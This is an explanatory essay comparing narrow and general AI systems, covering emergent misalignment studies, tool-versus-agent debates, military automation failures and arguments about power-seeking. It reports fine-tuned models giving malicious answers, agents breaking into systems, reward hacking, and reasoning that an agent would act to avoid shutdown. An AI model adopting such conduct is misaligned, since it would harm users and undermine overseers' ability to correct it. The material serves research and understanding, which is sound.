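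- $\mathbf{p}$ is the network's list of move probabilities, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is a better list, which the program gets by using the network to explore 800 simulated continuations. The second term is smallest when the two lists match.
- $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and $c$ controls a penalty that stops them from growing too large.

AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games against itself. Another 44 billion would make it better at predicting results and choosing moves, but the training formula rewards nothing else. Its output would still be one of 4,672 moves, so even if the network somehow formed an opinion about a person, it could express that opinion only through its choice of move.

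Silver and colleagues used the same AlphaZero algorithm for chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, but they trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, notes that the input and output layers also differ from game to game. The shogi network chooses among 11,259 encoded moves and the Go network among 362. A Go board has 19 × 19 points, so the chess network couldn't take a Go position as input. The learning method is fairly general, but every system it produces is narrow, and people have to set up and train a new one for each game.

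### How a language model gets its range

A language model starts with an objective that looks no broader than AlphaZero's. Its developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. This is the same kind of calculation as the second term of AlphaZero's formula, with tokens in place of chess moves.

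A language model's breadth comes from its training data. A model predicts the last line of a worked sum better if it can add, and the next line of a computer program better if it has some grasp of what the program does. Training on text that covers most of what people write about rewards thousands of such abilities at once, though nobody lists them. Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions by training it further on many kinds of task, using example answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions.

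The range of things a system's outputs can mean matters as much as its data. A language model is general because a string of tokens can be a recipe, a threat, a working program or a chess move. The number of possible outputs doesn't explain its generality, since there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 20 tokens in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000, but about 10¹⁴⁷ possible sequences of 40 encoded chess moves.

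A language model's output can also be a tool call, a line in an agreed format that names another program and specifies what it should do. Ordinary software reads the line, runs the program and returns the result to the model as more text. A developer can often add a new tool by describing it in a paragraph, without retraining the model. Giving AlphaZero's chess network a new kind of action would mean rebuilding its output and retraining it.

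Narrow products become general in practice when their makers either build them on a general-purpose model or connect several narrow parts under something that coordinates them.

### A narrow product on a general model

If an airline builds a chatbot on a language model to answer questions about luggage, the chatbot is single-purpose only because of its instructions and perhaps some fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The underlying model can still write software or discuss divorce. The same is true of the military products that companies now build on such models.

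Fine-tuning a model for one task can also change how it behaves on other tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, discovered this by accident. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for computer code. Each request came with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected. When the researchers then asked one model to rate its own alignment, meaning how well its aims fit human values, it answered 40 out of 100.

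That low score led Betley's team to try innocent questions on unrelated subjects. One fine-tuned model suggested that a woman tired of her husband should bake him muffins containing antifreeze. Another answer expressed a wish to kill humans who were dangerous to the model. The training examples contained nothing like this. The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. The lower figure is the fairer estimate because, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Betley's team picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. The effect also varied between models. GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the question asked for code, whereas El País'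 *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026), a report on the version of the research published in *Nature*, gives a rate of 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

In a control experiment, Betley's team trained a model on the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. This model did not become misaligned. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, later examined the training signals from both sets of examples and found that they often pulled the model in unrelated or opposite directions, although the answers were identical. The misalignment therefore depends on what the exchange implies about the assistant as well as on the code.

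Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Training on only about 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

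Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the result for GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, they found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Small models are not necessarily safe, however. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time after training on wrong advice. The content and format of the training examples also seem to matter. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues kept the content of their examples but changed the format, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

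According to El País, Betley's team found that stopping the training early could not separate the intended skill from the unwanted behaviour, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that it usually could. They saved copies of their models during training, and in five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, an earlier copy had learned at least 90 per cent of the skill without becoming misaligned. Seven runs is a small sample. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders such copies of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained that model more gently instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

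The cause is also disputed. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to unpleasant characters, which the model had presumably picked up from its original training text. Strengthening one of these patterns made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Giordani argues that fine-tuning merely wears away earlier safety training and exposes what was there before. Wang and colleagues have evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because a GPT-4o that had never received safety training showed no general misalignment until they fine-tuned it on bad advice.

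Li and colleagues think explanations based on characters leave too much out. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples, and the closest questions tended to produce the most misaligned answers. The correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character showed no such trend.

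The exact rates deserve caution. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that the rates vary with the questions, the AI model that grades the answers, and the score that counts as misaligned. They also consider the cause unresolved, because researchers have supported each explanation with different models and data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect more fragile than earlier work suggested, though its experiments did produce it.

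None of these experiments made a narrow system general. GPT-4o could already write about murder and world domination before the fine-tuning, which changed when it did so and brought these subjects into conversations unrelated to code. AlphaZero couldn't fail in this way, because training it on terrible chess would only make it play terrible chess.

### Connecting narrow parts

A phone can combine a speech recogniser, a translation program and a speech synthesiser into an interpreter, which does a job none of the three can do alone. The combination is still narrow, because its designers fixed the order in which the parts run. A system that handles requests nobody planned for has to choose which parts to use and in what order. Ten parts allow 1,000 chains of three, most of them useless, so the choice takes some understanding of both the parts and the request.

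In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler based a general theory on this kind of arrangement. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform tasks for people, such as translation or engineering design, whereas most earlier studies of superintelligence had imagined a single mind pursuing its own goals. One of the services develops new services, so if nothing in the collection can do a job, it can produce something that will. The collection as a whole is then generally intelligent, though no individual system needs to be.

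In Drexler's account, AI tools help engineers build better AI tools, so progress can speed up enormously without the self-rewriting program found in the usual story of runaway self-improvement. Such a system could supply agents, but progress doesn't depend on them. Drexler warned that the same services could help people build dangerous agents and give bad actors new powers, and he didn't claim that developing AI this way would make it safe.

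After GPT-4 came out in 2023, Drexler reviewed his predictions and admitted that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single model could now translate, answer medical questions and write code. He still thought his theory fitted well, because developers were using instructions and fine-tuning to put general models into focused roles. But he conceded that language models had weakened his argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, because they showed that one system could have very broad abilities. General agents might therefore be easier to build than he had believed. He still considered them riskier than equally capable teams of task-focused systems, and he expected people to build them anyway.

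The coordinator is now often a language model, so the second route to generality tends to rely on the first. This also weakens one advantage of separate services. If ten services are the same model in ten roles, a fault in that model can affect all ten. A separate translation program with its own narrow outputs offers more protection than a general model instructed to translate.

### Tools and agents

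Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why people would build systems that act if they could get expert help from systems that only answer questions. He raised this objection in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, while the driver decides whether to follow it.

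Karnofsky distinguished two ways of using the same calculation. A tool works out which action would best achieve some result, then explains the action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. The two differ in autonomy rather than generality. Karnofsky argued that even a very powerful AI could remain a tool, and that many of the frightening scenarios had assumed an agent without justifying it.

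His proposal works best when people can check the advice. A driver can see that a route leads into a lake, but few people can review a 10,000-line program before running it. If they run it anyway, the system has in effect acted without supervision.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) made a different argument against the proposal. The "want" in the title refers to incentives, one of which is speed. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a machine needs two seconds for each, and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one. The job takes over 53 minutes with approvals and three minutes and 20 seconds without them. A firm that removes the person can charge less than a firm that doesn't, even if both would prefer to keep the person there.

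Branwen also argues that acting makes a system better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to collect, run an experiment, look something up or spend longer on a hard part of the problem, while a pure tool has to work with whatever its users provide. If he is right, restricting AI to advice would make the advice worse, so even people who want only good answers would have a reason to build agents.

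Products released in 2025 moved in the direction Branwen predicted. In January OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser for customers, and in July it combined Operator with a research product to make ChatGPT agent. Anthropic released a coding agent, Claude Code, the same year. Coding illustrates both of Branwen's arguments. If an assistant only suggests code, the programmer has to run it and report every error, which takes longer, and the assistant can't check whether its code works. By July 2026, OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

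These examples don't show how much of the change came from competition and how much from better results, which are hard to separate when a product is both faster and more accurate. Tools also remain in use. Many people use chatbots only to ask questions, and a company that needs to read postcodes has little reason to buy an agent.

Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents also persists within the agents, as requests for permission. At launch, ChatGPT agent had to ask before taking consequential actions such as making purchases, and Claude Code normally asks before it changes files or runs most commands. But users of Claude Code can approve whole categories of command in advance or turn the requests off altogether, and they have a reason to because each request interrupts their work.

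## How do single-purpose military systems fail?

A single-purpose military system can do its job badly, or do it as designed in conditions the design doesn't suit. Either failure can kill people, even though the system never does anything outside its job.

The way engineers build a system affects how it fails. In rule-based automation, people write the rules, such as one that classifies an object as a missile if it follows a certain path at a certain speed. In machine learning, which produced AlphaZero and the language models, a program derives its rules from examples. The Patriot air defence system and Cold War nuclear warning systems used written rules. Lavender and the vision software on many recent drones use machine learning.

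### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, it can't fire until an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none did any damage. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

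The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A friendly aircraft should answer a coded radio query, called "identification friend or foe", but that system failed. The battery was allowed to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, so it fired, killing both airmen. According to The Register (2004), the British defence ministry also blamed the inexperience of the American crew, who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

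Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the second case in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado incident, commanders put the launchers on standby so that the system could keep tracking targets in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the radar report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible shot. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

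As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, its own seeker began searching for a target. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this unfair because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do and the board judged them in hindsight.

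The Defense Science Board found that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed badly, as it often had in exercises, and that batteries were poorly connected to other air defence units. It also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation. The Army had trained crews to trust the software, which would have made sense during a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 friendly flights. Sixty Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate was likely to produce an accident.

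This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was built for and those it is used in. The term comes from machine learning, but the problem affects written rules too. One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the Patriot's automatic mode took its firing logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Riskier firing logic was acceptable for Safeguard because it would fire only in a nuclear war, but the Patriot worked lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

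A simple calculation shows why the same rule can be right for one of these jobs and wrong for the other. Let $p$ be the probability that an object is an enemy missile, $C_m$ the cost of letting a missile through and $C_f$ the cost of shooting down a friend. Firing has the lower expected cost when

$$p \, C_m > (1-p) \, C_f$$

If letting a missile through is 99 times as bad as hitting a friendly aircraft, firing makes sense whenever $p$, the probability that the target is a missile, is above 1 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, $p$ must be above 50 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that the Patriot performed this calculation. But any rule for firing trades off one mistake against the other, and a trade-off that suits nuclear war is dangerous near a busy airbase. A system that uses it there has the wrong objective, even if it follows its rules perfectly.

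Researchers disagree about what was mainly at fault. Hawley emphasises poor training and the Army's excessive trust in automation. *Machine Failing* (2024) studies four military accidents, including the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It argues that better organisational culture could not have prevented the Patriot's malfunction, which it attributes to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who wrote it. The two explanations are fairly compatible in the F/A-18 case, where better software might not have reported the false missile and a better-trained officer might have known that "ready" meant "fire".

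### Three false warnings of nuclear war

On 9 November 1979, four years before *WarGames* came out, officers at NORAD mistook a simulated attack for a real one, as officers do in the film. Their screens showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Ten fighter aircraft took off, as did the flying command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board. Other warning systems detected no launches, and officers called off the alert.

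GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, found that test data had entered the computers handling live warnings. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software for testing the computers had somehow passed its simulated attack to the regular warning display, and newspapers were wrong to blame somebody for loading the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force's chief of staff that a four-month investigation had failed to reproduce the fault. He couldn't say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD later spent $16 million on a separate test centre.

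The system had 84 computers and more than ten million instructions, so even with written rules the investigators could not trace the error fully.

The next year's false warnings came from a faulty chip, which reportedly cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command centres to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some zeros to twos.

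*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, describes a false alert on 3 June 1980. At 2:26 a.m. in Washington, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later, it showed more. NORAD's staff said by telephone that they had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews still started their engines so that they could escape if the attack was real. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, adds that a screen at the Pentagon later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

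The officers soon realised the data was wrong because the radars and satellites had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and they differed between command centres. NORAD's staff couldn't see the false figures because their own screens received data by another route. NORAD ran the same equipment again on 6 June to recreate the fault, and the bomber crews had to start their engines a second time. Afterwards, NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added a screen showing what it was sending to everyone else.

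One of these false alarms reached Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night. An aide told him 2,200 missiles were on the way, and he was about to call the president when the aide rang back to say it was a mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, gives 3 June 1980. The later date fits a nighttime call better, since the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m.

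On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker near Moscow where the Soviet Union monitored its early-warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile, then four more. The satellite had actually picked up sunlight reflected from clouds above missile silos in Montana. The system's designers had foreseen this problem, but according to RFE/RL, the program that should have filtered out reflections failed.

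Petrov thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the satellite system had flaws. He judged the warning false within about five minutes. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts that ground radar showed nothing unusual minutes later, when it would have detected real missiles.

Kimball says that Petrov refused to pass on the alert, while the Sun Journal says that he called his superiors and told them it was a false alarm. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that an automatic alert had already gone to the general staff. If so, he contributed by telling his superiors not to believe it. He later admitted that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure the alarm was false.

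### Why most alarms are false

Petrov's doubts were reasonable for a statistical reason as well. When an event is extremely rare, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. The detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. The probability that an alarm means an attack is then

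$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.000001}{0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.001 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.00099$$

or about one in 1,000. Over a million days, which is more than 2,700 years, we would expect one attack and about 1,000 false alarms. A detector that caught every single attack would barely change the answer, because nearly all the alarms come from peaceful days. Reducing the false alarms to one day in 10,000 would raise the probability to about one in 100.

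The chance of an attack is unknown, but American records have the same pattern. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 formal conferences held to assess possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, about one every four days. Officers escalated four cases to a more senior conference, and none was an attack. Another 3,703 conferences dealt with routine events, such as changes to the sensors.

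A second, independent sensor makes warnings much more reliable. If both detectors in the example have the same error rates and fail for unrelated reasons, they will raise false alarms on the same day only once in a million days. When both go off, the chance of a real attack is about one in two. American warning procedures already relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine and ground radar tracked the missile itself, so sunlight on clouds could set off a false alarm from the satellites but not from the radar.

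Two screens are not independent checks if they receive the same bad data. In June 1980, a faulty chip corrupted messages after NORAD's computers had processed the sensor data. More satellites wouldn't have prevented that, but comparing the messages with the sensors' direct reports exposed the mistake.

The right response to an alarm also depends on world events. If a severe crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 per day, a single alarm would be real about half the time. When Petrov received the warning in September 1983, relations between the superpowers were very poor, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. He therefore couldn't safely dismiss the warning just because most warnings are false.

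People can also become too skeptical of warnings after false alarms. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether staff could handle a real attack if it followed a burst of faulty data.

### Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli system, scores people on how likely they are to be militants. Radar can usually confirm within minutes whether a missile is in the air, but membership of an armed group is harder to observe, and a wrong answer may never be discovered.

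The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. They said the system learned from information about known militants, then looked for similar patterns among nearly everyone in Gaza. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's score. At one point Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

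According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 10 per cent were wrong. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in just over 200 hours.

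The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence from different sources, and that analysts checked each target independently. The error rate remains an allegation because the officers were anonymous and outsiders haven't been able to check the sample. Even if it is correct, it only measures how often the system disagreed with the army's own view of who was a militant.

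The officers' explanations for the mistakes are plausible. Police and civil defence workers often have communication patterns similar to militants', and some people shared a militant's name or nickname. People displaced by war also lend, lose and replace phones, so the person using a phone may no longer be the one the army associates with its number. A model trained on peacetime habits would be less reliable in those conditions.

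One officer said that the training examples for "Hamas operative" included civil defence workers. As with the Patriot's inherited firing logic, the system could work as designed and still serve the wrong goal. An investigator might find a line in written rules that treats civil defence workers as targets, but when a system learns from examples, the mistake's influence is spread throughout the model. A few wrong examples can also affect the scores of people who merely resemble them.

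### Automation bias

The human check failed in both Patriot shootings and, if the officers' account is right, did little with Lavender. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit called automation bias. After the shootings, the general in charge of Army air defence complained of "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. He asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

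Hawley argues that people are very bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. They have to notice its rare mistakes and understand the situation well enough to intervene, sometimes within seconds. Doing less of the work themselves also makes them worse at it. According to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley found that similar mistakes still occurred during software tests.

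More training is only part of the solution. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. The Patriot's automatic mode was especially hard to supervise because operators had few points at which they could adjust its decisions without taking over completely.

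Petrov did better than the Patriot crews partly because he could check the computer's report against other information. He knew roughly what an American attack should look like, and radar would soon confirm or contradict the satellite. An officer with 20 seconds and a score has neither advantage. Petrov's decision is also a single case. Nobody knows how many officers would have made the same one, and his own uncertainty suggests he might have chosen differently.

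Human judgement on its own is not very reliable either. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, reports that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Too little trust in a machine can also be dangerous. Hawley supports highly automatic defences against large missile attacks, because a crew that checked every target would be overwhelmed.

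In 2003, two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights, so about one flight in 20,000 ended in such a loss. The first figure is more useful for judging a decision to fire, and the second for estimating a pilot's risk on any one flight.

### Drones and deception

Machine learning makes distribution shift harder to notice. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cautions that learned systems perform worse outside their training conditions, unpredictably and without warning. A person can say they don't recognize a vehicle, but an image classifier with three possible labels has to choose one unless its designers gave it a way to decline. Its confidence score may not reveal the problem, because the score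 can be high even when the model mislabels an unfamiliar image.

An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a robot that its developers had trained to detect people, using examples of Marines walking around. Two Marines somersaulted across the field, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. Children could have recognised the people under the box, but the robot's training examples contained nothing similar.

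Deceiving sensors is much older than machine learning. Pilots have long dropped burning flares to draw heat-seeking missiles away from their engines. When a system follows written rules, engineers who know how those rules work can usually identify what will fool it and add another rule. If a disguise such as a cardboard box fools a learned system, they can add examples of it to the training data and test the system again, but they have no complete list of the other disguises that might work.

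These weaknesses matter more as drones take over the final part of an attack. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Some drones therefore carry software that keeps following the target a pilot has selected, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

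That is a large military advantage, which explains why armies want such software despite its faults. But the estimate only measures how often drones reach their targets, not how often they hit the wrong thing. A drone could lose its target behind a tree and continue towards a similar vehicle. ARI points out that autonomy is most useful where communications fail, which is also where people are least able to correct a mistake. A pilot who sees the drone heading for the wrong vehicle can turn it away only if the link still works.

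### When automatic systems react to each other

Two systems can also cause trouble together even when each follows its own rules correctly. The biologist Michael Eisen found a harmless example in 2011, when two Amazon sellers were using software to price the same book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its competitor's, and the other at 1.270589 times. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268, enough to take a 50-dollar book past 23 million dollars in 55 rounds. The real price did exceed that before anybody intervened.

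Military systems could escalate in a similar way if one side's automatic defence treated the other's as an attack. No war has started like this, but the false warnings of 1980 had some of the same features. A duty officer at the Pentagon called a high-level conference, mainly to confirm that there was no threat and end the incident. This triggered a standard procedure that sent up a command aircraft in the Pacific after NORAD had already declared the alarm false. Journalists then asked whether Soviet officers might see American alert measures on their screens and respond with their own. An American official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

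People carried out most of those steps, which gave them time to stop. Automatic systems can complete many rounds before anyone notices the first. Neither side can fully test the interaction in advance because opponents don't share their software.

### What these systems didn't do

In none of these cases did the machine try to get around the people in charge. The clearest example is the second Patriot shooting. The system was in automatic mode but couldn't fire because its launchers were on standby. It didn't try to change their status or persuade anyone to do so, because it had no way to choose such actions and its rules didn't call for them. It fired only after an officer took the launchers off standby without realising what would happen.

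A general-purpose agent with the same job and access to the command network could, in principle, treat the standby setting as another obstacle to reaching its target, much as WOPR treats the missing launch codes. Lavender, a scoring program, might give a civil defence worker a dangerously high score, but it can't hide its mistakes from an analyst with enough time to look for them.

This makes such failures easier to correct once people have found the cause, though that may happen only after somebody has died. When NORAD stopped trusting the computer that was adding twos to its messages, it switched to a backup with different hardware and software, and the faulty computer could not keep sending warnings.

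## How do general-purpose agents fail?

Like a Patriot or an early-warning computer, a general-purpose agent can misread its inputs or work badly in conditions its developers never tested. But the agent also chooses its own series of actions, so it can pursue the goal people gave it by means they never approved, such as breaking into someone else's computer.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Acting outside authorised scope means doing something without permission. A student who fills an essay with long words because the examiner likes them is hacking the reward. A student who breaks into the school office to change the mark is hacking the reward and also acting outside authorised scope.

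Narrow systems can hack rewards too. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same few targets, and never finished the race. This did no harm because the program could only steer a boat in a game. A general-purpose agent with the same tendency has many more ways to raise its score, and some of them could misuse or damage other people's property.

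### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with other goals. A good chess program, for example, protects its queen even though only the final result counts, because a side with a queen wins more often. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Staying in operation and acquiring resources are the usual examples. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that is given the job of proving a famous mathematical conjecture and turns the whole planet into computing equipment to help with the proof.

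Suppose an agent has to repair a large program by tomorrow morning. The repair takes hundreds of actions, so the agent will fail if somebody switches it off at midnight. It can predict that failure if its model of the world includes the computer it runs on and the person who can switch it off. If one of its possible actions would prevent the interruption, a plan that includes this action is more likely to succeed than one that leaves it out. An agent that simply picks the plan most likely to succeed will choose a plan that includes this action, unless something in its goal counts against doing so.

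The argument works only if the system meets three conditions, and a missile-defence computer and a frontier agent do very differently on them.

| Condition | Missile-defence computer | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its objective reaches beyond one output | Partly: it follows a target for a while, but decides about each target separately | Yes: it works towards a result that may take hundreds of steps |
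| Its model of the world includes itself and its overseers | No: it has data on positions, speeds and radio replies | Largely: its training text describes AI systems, tests and the people who run them |
| Its action space contains ways to gain access or avoid interruption | No: it can track, classify and fire | Yes, if it has tools for running programs, using the internet or sending messages |

A more advanced missile-defence computer could fully meet the first condition. If it saved interceptors for a later attack, saving ammunition would be one of its instrumental goals. It still wouldn't resist being switched off, because its model of the battle wouldn't include the switch. The exception is a machine such as Colossus, which understands who is about to disconnect it and also controls powerful weapons.

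For a general-purpose model, the third condition depends mainly on its tools. A chatbot that can only answer questions may know a lot about off switches, but it can't affect one unless it persuades a person to help.

### A theorem about shutdown

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador in their 2019 essay "Don't Fear the Terminator", think this argument attributes human instincts to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to settle mathematically whether the argument depends on such instincts.

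In this model, the world is a set of states, each with a reward, and the agent moves between states by taking actions. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

In the simplest case, the agent can either let itself be shut down or continue to any one of $n$ other final outcomes. Nobody knows what the agent's goal is, so we draw a reward for each of the $n + 1$ outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Every outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is the best outcome with probability $1/(n+1)$, so

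$$P(\text{continuing is best}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

If an agent is equally likely to prefer any of the outcomes available to it, the probability that it prefers an alternative to shutdown is 50 per cent with one alternative, 75 per cent with three and 99 per cent with 99. This doesn't require the agent to dislike shutdown, because any single outcome is unlikely to be the best of a hundred.

Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on random draws. Four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to shutdown and three alternatives in 24 ways, and 18 of these give the highest reward to one of the alternatives. The general theorem covers much more complicated worlds. If the agent's other options include a copy of what shutdown offers, and the agent is judged by its average reward over an unlimited time, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour continuing as favour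 shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player dies if a ghost catches him. For most ways of assigning rewards to the states of the game, the best policy avoids the ghosts, even though most of those rewards have nothing to do with the real score.

An optimal agent doesn't always keep as many options open as it can. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a longer route leads to three destinations and a shortcut leads to only two of them. If arriving sooner is even slightly better, the shortcut is best for two thirds of randomly chosen rewards.

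The main objection to applying the theorem is that it concerns optimal policies for arbitrary rewards, while companies train imperfect systems on rewards they have chosen. In the example with four rewards, six of the 24 arrangements make shutdown the best outcome, and a developer who wants a system that accepts shutdown needs only one of them. We can't infer from this count how often real training will find one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated settings, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

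Later work answered part of this objection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to systems that make decisions in many other ways, provided that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states that trained systems tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward from their training.

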